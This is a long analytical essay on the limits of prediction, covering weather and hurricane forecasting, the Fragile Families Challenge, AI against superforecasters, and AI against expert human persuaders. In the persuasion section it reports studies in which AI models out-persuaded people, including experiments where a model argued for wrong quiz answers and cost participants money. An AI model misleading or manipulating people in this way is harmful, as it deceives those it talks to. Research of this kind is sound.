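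The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that there may be a fixed limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so errors in them grow faster. Those errors then spread to larger scales. Suppose a model can forecast for 7 days, and a grid twice as fine lets it capture eddies in which errors grow twice as fast. The finer grid then adds only 3.5 days. The next refinement adds 1.75 days, and each one after that adds half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 14 days however fine the grid becomes.

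Lorenz calculated a different prediction limit for each size of motion. The limit was about an hour for a single cumulus cloud, a few days for the highs and lows on a weather map, and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The result holds only if small motions carry enough energy.

### The origin of the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though many people credit Lorenz. Errors had doubled in five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and Charney's group extrapolated from that figure to a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

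Other estimates from the same decade were longer. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, one set of runs in the 1966 report took 19 to 29 days to lose all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere, depending on the form of the initial error. Lorenz suggested "perhaps three weeks" but warned that the assumptions behind it could not be rigorously defended. Lorenz (1975) later pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability will eventually decay but does not determine how fast.

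Researchers have to use models to estimate how fast forecast errors grow, so their estimates change as models improve. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which cutting the initial error to a tenth of its current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In more detailed simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts cancels some random errors and preserves some skill for about 23 days.

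Researchers traditionally base the two-week figure on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, according to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024). About half the atmosphere's mass lies below this height, which varies smoothly over long distances and is much easier to predict than the location of a thunderstorm.

### Forecasts beyond two weeks, in hindsight

Conventional weather models solve equations for the movement of air and heat. AI models instead learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next by training on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Vonich and Hakim used Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an AI model, to test the two-week limit on weather forecasts.

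Researchers ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with the weather that followed. They adjusted each starting state slightly to reduce the forecast's error, and repeated this many times. The average adjustment was about as large as a typical error in estimating the state of the atmosphere. The adjustments reduced the mean squared error ten days ahead by 86%.

For 61 of the starting times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather. Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful if its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. By this standard, the adjusted forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height were useful for 27.5 days.

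Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least 30 days. But a starting state chosen in hindsight may also compensate for later disturbances that no instrument could have detected on the first day. The experiment therefore shows that the two-week limit is less certain than textbooks suggest, but it does not show that a forecaster with only today's measurements can predict further ahead.

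### The missing butterfly effect

AI models are an uncertain guide to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because small errors grow differently in them than in the real atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four AI models that each produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. Differences between the forecasts spread to larger scales, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors, known as the butterfly effect.

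*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The researchers tested the idea on an artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A model trained on only the slow variables, at long time intervals, predicted them well but showed no butterfly effect. In a model trained on all the variables, at short intervals, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the system itself, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

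They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the weather by different amounts of time. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days, but small errors grew more realistically in the second. (The second version also takes 24 times as many steps, so ordinary mistakes have more chances to build up.)

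An AI model can apparently learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without tracking the small motions. This helps it approach the ceiling. But the real atmosphere still contains the small motions, so slow error growth inside the model doesn't prove that the ceiling is high.

It is also unclear how often the butterfly effect limits real forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were in the broad weather patterns. If that is typical, measuring those patterns better could improve forecasts even if the smallest eddies remain unobserved.

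Researchers have misjudged limits on weather forecasting before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed a method much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks for a past day that closely resembles today. Neural networks learn more general rules and can apply what they learn from one region to similar conditions in another, so 40 years of records were enough for good forecasts.

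### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasts a few days ahead had considerable room for improvement, whatever the ultimate limit is. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in tests on tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its AI model predicted a storm's track, strength and extent of winds more than a day earlier than other leading models could with similar accuracy. Google DeepMind equates this gain with about ten years of progress at the rate of the past two decades.

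The gain in predicting storm strength was especially surprising. A storm's track depends mostly on large air currents, but its strength depends on small-scale processes near its centre, and forecasters had thought that only a very fine grid could capture them. Google DeepMind's model uses grid cells of 28 by 28 kilometres, and its developers don't fully understand why it works so well. It learned from historical records of nearly 5,000 storms as well as from global weather data.

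The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. The centre's specialists compare and blend the output of several models, and also use live data from aircraft and satellites. Their official forecasts are a demanding human benchmark because they have access to many of the best tools.

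WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, reports results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well as they did. Another program, which combines the best models and corrects their biases, predicted strength better than both, so the official forecasts had room to improve on strength as well as track.

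The comparison of tracks is slightly unfair to the human forecasters, who knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast have trouble using a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the AI model had the lower average error, but its predicted track jumped around while the official one shifted gradually east. A score that included consistency as well as accuracy might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

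Lowry also describes an AI model from the European weather centre that predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but was worse at predicting strength than a simple average of past storms. In August 2026 its developers added a small correction to the output. In tests on the 2025 storms, this cut the error in strength by two thirds, so at least that much of the error had been reducible.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

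The Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017, tested how well researchers could predict people's lives. It used data from a study of children born around 2000 in large American cities. Interviewers had collected information about more than 4,200 families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They asked about income, health, relationships, schools and neighbourhoods, and spoke to parents, teachers and the children.

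The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables from birth to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had been evicted. Participants could train their models on the outcomes of half of the families. The organisers kept back the outcomes of 1,591 families for the final test. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* puts the number of teams at 160, and their methods ranged from models based on social theory to machine learning with very many variables.

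The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average of the training data and 1 for perfect predictions. The best R² for grades was 0.19, so the mean squared error was 19% lower than from guessing the average. The typical error in grade points was only about 10% lower, since √0.81 = 0.9. Scores for the other outcomes were low too. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who ran the Challenge, reported in 2020 that the best entries were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables.

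Accuracy would have given a different impression. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so always predicting "not evicted" would have been right about 94% of the time without identifying any evictions. Knowing only how common an outcome is does not raise R², so R² better measures how well a model tells families apart.

### Children whose grades surprised the models

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions were so poor (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades or the prediction. Grades ran from 1.00 to 4.00, and the names are pseudonyms.

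| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave her family support that the survey had missed |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She had severe conflicts with her mother, which the survey recorded only as "not very close" |

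Charles's grades recovered once his mother found out and moved him back upstairs. Another child, Bella, had a happy early childhood, but her father died after the last survey that the models could use. She struggled at school and eventually dropped out.

Lundberg and colleagues attribute such cases to irreducible error, because children with identical survey answers at age 9 can go on to have very different grades. Learning error, their term for the reducible part, may also have been large, because the models had only 2,121 families to learn from. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000, a model of only their separate effects and pairwise combinations would have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

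Collecting data on more families would reduce only the learning error. Asking more questions would reduce irreducible error, but the added measurements could make the models harder to fit.

The interviews are better at suggesting causes than at measuring their importance. Some children with helpful grandparents must also have had poor grades, and 40 families are too few to show how much a question about grandparents would improve predictions. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they expected to greatly improve them.

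### Missing measurements, weak learning and chance

Much of what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible would disappear with a better survey. Yan and Rahal therefore divide the error more finely:

actual outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from measuring the outcome better + gain from measuring the inputs better + chance

By this division, the errors for Lola and Hennessey came at least partly from poor measurement of the inputs, since more detailed questions at age 9 could have revealed their circumstances. Charles's case involves how the outcome was measured. If the aim was to predict his general performance at school, his average over several years would have been a better measure than one bad term. Bella's father's death may have been pure chance for anyone making a prediction when she was 9, unless his medical records already contained a warning.

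Some newer studies use much richer information. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model similar to a language model on Danish population registers, treating each life as a sequence of events, and used it to predict early death and aspects of personality. Tobias Wolfram and colleagues (2022) analyzed childhood essays by computer to predict cognitive ability and education. Yan and Rahal take such work as a sign that high accuracy is becoming possible. But these studies predicted different outcomes for different people than the Challenge did, so they don't show how much more accurate its predictions could have been. To find out, researchers would have to add the new information to predictions of the same outcome for the same families.

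### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose researchers in three towns survey children at age 9 and predict their grades at 15. The best R² is 0.19 in each town, but for a different reason.

| Town | What determines the rest of the variation in grades | What would improve predictions at age 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A lottery held when the children are 14 | Nothing |
| B | Help from a neighbour, which began before age 9 but isn't in the survey | One more question |
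| C | A complicated combination of existing survey answers | More families or a better model |

The models score the same in all three towns, but only in town A have they reached the ceiling; in the other two, a perfect score is possible. If the neighbour's help in town B is unrelated to every survey answer, even a survey of a million families there would look just like one from town A. Researchers could tell the two towns apart only by measuring something new, and even then, if predictions didn't improve, that would prove little, because the researchers might have asked the wrong question.

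Weather researchers are better placed than social scientists to estimate the limit on prediction, because they know the main equations that govern the atmosphere. Social scientists have no comparable equations for how a child's life unfolds. Weather researchers can run a simulation twice with a tiny difference at the start and see how quickly the two versions diverge. This gives an estimate of the limit that doesn't rely on the scores of existing forecasts, though it does depend on the quality of the simulation.

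Conventional forecasts had already shown that today's weather contains much information about the next several days. AI weather models could learn from decades of global records, and forecasters could restart them with new measurements every few hours. In the Challenge, the models had one outcome each from about two thousand families and had to predict six years ahead without updates. A weather forecast for a particular afternoon six years from now would also be hardly better than the seasonal average.

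This explains why better methods helped so much more with hurricanes, but it doesn't show that life outcomes have a low ceiling. The Challenge compared complex models with a simple regression, not with people, so it also didn't measure how much machines could improve on human judgement. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the time span is very short or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts the later one well. Repeating the Challenge with yearly updates would show how much of the error came from events after age 9, though a model given those updates would no longer be predicting from the same input.

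## The dispute over forecasting and persuasion

The Fragile Families Challenge included no human predictions, but tournaments have scored skilled human forecasters on world events for years, and these forecasters now compete against AI. Researchers have also matched AI against expert human persuaders. These contests bear on a dispute about whether people are already close to the ceiling in forecasting and persuasion.

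### The claim and the reply

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from Knight Columbia, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They think machines surpassed people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters little in most other work. In many other areas, they write, much of the error is unavoidable and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predict, for example, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

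The prediction about persuasion doesn't cover changing somebody's opinion, because people usually lose nothing by adopting a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. They aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as badly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. They don't estimate the irreducible error in either task.

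The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting. Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters, who did better, and later forecasters improved on individual superforecasters by working in teams and weighting their predictions. Evolution also did not select our ancestors for accurate forecasting. The group concedes, however, that forecasting may have little room left to improve, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose this example well.

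The history is a good reason not to treat the current record as the ceiling. But it doesn't show how much improvement is still possible, because records can keep being broken while the gains shrink towards zero.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide a Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

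Suppose a forecaster answers 200 yes-or-no questions. She gives 100 of the events a probability of 80%, and 70 of them happen. She gives the other 100 a probability of 10%, and 10 of them happen. Overall, 40% of the events happen.

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Squared gap between the forecast and how often the events happened | ½ × (0.8 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.1 − 0.1)² | 0.005 |
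| Resolution | Squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency | ½ × (0.7 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.1 − 0.4)² | 0.090 |
| Uncertainty | Score for forecasting the overall frequency every time | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.240 |

Her Brier score is 0.005 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.155. Better calibration would help her very little, since saying 70% instead of 80% would only improve the score to 0.150. Large gains have to come from resolution, which means telling apart events that she now treats as equally likely. If someone could split her first 100 events into 50 with a 95% chance and 50 with a 45% chance, the score would improve to about 0.119.

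The uncertainty term is the score of a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen, not the irreducible error. A forecaster with perfect foresight would have a resolution of 0.240 and a Brier score of zero. The irreducible error lies somewhere between 0 and 0.240, depending on how much resolution the available information allows, and the woman's own forecasts don't show how much that is. The split can therefore show why one forecaster beats another, but not how far either is from the ceiling.

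### Markets and simple models

Researchers can look for the limit by checking how much accuracy improves when forecasters use much more information. In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. Reeves has since argued that the simple models may be close to the best anyone can do.

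Scott Alexander disputes this in an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. The simple football model used home advantage and each team's win-loss record. Adding those records to a model that used only home advantage had reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. So the market's small gain was still half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. The film model already included how many screens would show the film and how often people had searched for it online, which is enough to distinguish a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

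Alexander also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues want close games. They cap salaries and share out new talent to keep the teams evenly matched. Goel's team had anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis for games between a winning team and a losing one. One market's error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the simple model, so its advantage was still small.

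Alexander's better evidence comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events. In the football data, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score for answering 50% every time. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. World events, or at least those on Metaculus, must therefore be more predictable than football. But a tournament can increase this margin by including easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The comparison shows that a limit measured in sport doesn't apply to geopolitics, but it doesn't show how much the professionals could still improve.

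### Three guesses at a maximum

Alexander then guesses the maximum from the size of past improvements. The guesses use a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. The last column gives the average probability that the best possible AI would assign to an event that will happen, when the probability on a good prediction market is 50%.

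| Assumed lead of the best possible AI over the best people | Maximum score | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the lead of markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As large as Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the best chess programs' lead over top players | 85 | 62% |

The estimate of 56 takes the size of the improvement from Goel's study, although Alexander argues that sport is a poor guide to geopolitics. The estimate of 65 relies on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which is partly an advertisement and implies a score of 50. One reviewer of the essay thought 40 was more realistic, which would lower the estimated maximum from 65 to 45.

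The chess estimate is even more sensitive to Samotsvety's score. Alexander measures the programs' lead by the handicap they can give and rounds it to three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore adds three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals to Samotsvety's score. The estimate is 55 if Samotsvety scores 40 and 95 if it scores 50. A deeper problem is that all of a chess player's errors are reducible, because chess contains no chance, but some of a forecaster's errors are not.

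Alexander mainly wanted the three calculations to show what a further improvement of a familiar size would be worth. Even a move from 50% to 54% would be useful to someone who checks markets to learn whether a probability is closer to 55% or 75%. None of the calculations uses information about how predictable world events are. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

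### Superforecasters from 2024

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

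*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the human scores came from one set of forecasts, which 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. The AI systems answered different, mostly later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It warns that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and that its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

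Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, when they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The company also complains that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series.

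Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may simply copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data did no better than the market. The company says superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100%, compared with slightly over 90% in the market. A single correct forecast is weak evidence, because overconfident forecasters will sometimes be right.

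Dominus tested how much forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is strict because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the question and somewhat more accurate. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying it. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

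Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close to a convincing lead over the market. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions, against the market's 0.1003. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own set of questions. Both leads are statistically significant without the correction for 527 tests, and Dominus argues that they don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. If the leads are real, the market price is not the ceiling, and the market's error could fall by at least a sixth. But Cassi's lead is only 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters', a difference much smaller than the margin of error on either lead.

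### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters and a field of AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

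| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer score, and the interval in the table is derived from it. That interval is wide enough to include a moderate lead for either side, so the high p-value doesn't prove that the teams were equal.

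In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individual professionals still ranked ahead of individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. Adding weaker bots to the bot team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that in half an hour a forecasting bot can do research that would take a skilled person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the bots are not close to their ceiling, because some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they can't read certain web pages that people can. Human forecasters also have reducible error, because a geopolitical forecast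 can draw on everything public on the day, and no human team can read more than a tiny part of it.

### Plateau or crossing

Parity, a score of zero, can't show whether the bots will level off or keep improving, because they would reach it in either case.

The summer result is weak evidence of a slowdown. The bots had gained almost 19 points in the roughly nine months before spring 2026. At that pace, they would have gained about 8 more by summer and taken a clear lead, but they gained only 1. The margin of error on that change is about 7 points either way, so the old pace is just about possible. One season is also too short to judge by. The bots made no clear progress for four seasons, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, which could have been mistaken for a ceiling well below the professionals' level.

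Future seasons could settle the matter if the bots' lead grows large. A small lead would be hard to detect. If scores vary between questions as much as they did in spring 2026, a one-point lead would be statistically significant only with about 1,300 shared questions, thirteen times as many as in that season. A lead that stays at one or two points for several years, while AI continues to improve at other tasks, would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

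The human forecasters may also improve, however. De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If professionals adopt each new model as it appears, the score could stay near zero even though both teams are becoming more accurate. Comparing raw scores from different years doesn't solve this problem, because questions vary in difficulty. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to about 75.6, even though it was based on the same 2024 forecasts. It would be better to enter the same old bots every season and measure how far the newest ones beat them, though the old models' outdated knowledge would exaggerate the gain.

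Another test would be to average the professionals' and the bots' forecasts. If the average were reliably more accurate than either team alone, both teams would be below the ceiling. The gains from pooling doctors' diagnoses show in the same way that individual doctors are below the ceiling for diagnosis.

Some of the error in forecasts about AI is reducible. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One surprise could be bad luck, but forecasters could correct an error that goes in the same direction every year. Alexander also reports that AI is probably still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election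 result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, so a tie on ordinary questions doesn't show that the two would tie on other kinds.

### AI against expert persuaders

In persuasion, the performance ceiling is the largest average change that anyone could produce in a given audience under given conditions. Early comparisons of people and AI gave conflicting results about which was more persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that much of the disagreement came from differences in context.

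*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more demanding comparison. People in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 members of the public, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

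| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters received about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant. The best individual among the debaters and members of the public produced an estimated change of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

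Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

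This result counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because speed mattered a great deal in a task where they had expected it not to. They could still point out that the AI was no more persuasive per word than the best debaters, and that a team of people with a library of prepared text, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test, might have matched its pace. But individual experts conversing by text were clearly well below the ceiling.

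The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lasting lead was only 1.5 points.

### Persuasion at a cost

These results do not test the narrower prediction, because people gave up nothing by changing their ratings. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but participants could give up at most £1, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a test with twenty times as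 much at stake.

Results for opinions may not carry over to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to an AI model made people 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Facts helped change opinions but gave no extra help in getting people to act. The study had no human persuaders, and signing required only a name, an email address and agreement to receive updates.

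More money was at stake in a lottery in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided beforehand how much of it they would give to charity. Those who had talked to ChatGPT planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant. Nobody had told the advisers to persuade anyone, and ChatGPT mostly supported what people already wanted to do, so the experiment provides little evidence of how persuasive it could be if told to persuade.

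The closest test of the prediction is a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a human or AI persuader argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, and its arguments for wrong answers cost some quiz takers money. In a second experiment, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than people only when it argued for the right answer.

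Those quiz takers acted against their own interest, but they lost little and didn't know they were losing anything. Misleading people about a fact is different from persuading them to knowingly make a large sacrifice. Con artists sometimes talk people out of their life savings, often over weeks of contact, and no experiment has compared AI with people at anything similar. Researchers can't ethically cause such losses, so evidence about high stakes may have to come from records of real fraud. Those records would include the number of victims who lost money but rarely the number of people approached without success, and comparing success rates requires both.

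## Judging a task in advance: the example of medical images

Neither side in the dispute over forecasting and persuasion estimated how much of the error is unavoidable. But for some tasks, a rough estimate is possible before any machine matches human performance. Medical images are well suited to this because doctors often learn later what a patient had and can then check what the earlier image showed.

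### Five questions to ask

An estimate of headroom needs a stated input, a definition of a right answer, a scoring rule and a human level. With these fixed, it helps to ask the following questions in order:

1. Who supplies the answer key? If it consists of people's opinions, a machine that sees more than they do will lose points for it. If it comes from a later fact, such as a biopsy or an election result, a machine can outscore everyone.
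2. Could the input contain signals that people don't use? This is likelier if they never had a reason to look for them, or never found out whether their guesses were right.
3. Do people improve when they pool their answers, take more time or use better tools? Any gain from the same input is proven headroom.
4. What do the estimates from labelled data and learning curves suggest? They are only as good as the labels behind them.
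5. How much depends on chance after the input is recorded? No analysis of today's photograph can reveal an accident that happens next week.

The answer key comes first because it affects how to interpret everything else. If the labels are opinions, for example, even a perfect estimator measures only how predictable those opinions are.

The estimate should be a range. The lower end is the improvement that people have already shown to be possible, and the upper end is all human error except the part that depends on later chance. Whoever makes the estimate should also name a result that would change it, since otherwise nobody could tell if it was wrong.

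### Reading sex from the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a Google model on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The model's most surprising ability was telling men from women. Its AUC was 0.97, which means that for a randomly chosen man and woman, the model gives the man's photograph the higher "male" score 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

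Eye doctors had not known that retinal photographs contain information about a patient's sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) write in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that retina specialists cannot readily tell a patient's sex from these images. Specialists also had little reason to learn, because the patient's sex is in the medical record.

The researchers could find the signal only because their labels came from patient records. If eye doctors had labelled the photographs by looking at them, the labels would have been little better than chance, and a model could have learned almost nothing from them. With many such guesses per photograph, the soft-label method would have estimated the lowest possible error at near 50%, even though Korot and colleagues' model got only 13.5% wrong.

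Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated this surprising result, which could come from a quirk of the data. Korot's team then reached an AUC of 0.93 with a model it trained using an automated tool, without writing code. The team tested the model on 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, photographed with a different camera. It was right for 85.4% of those with a healthy fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, but only 69.4% of those with disease there. This suggests the model relies partly on the anatomy of the fovea.

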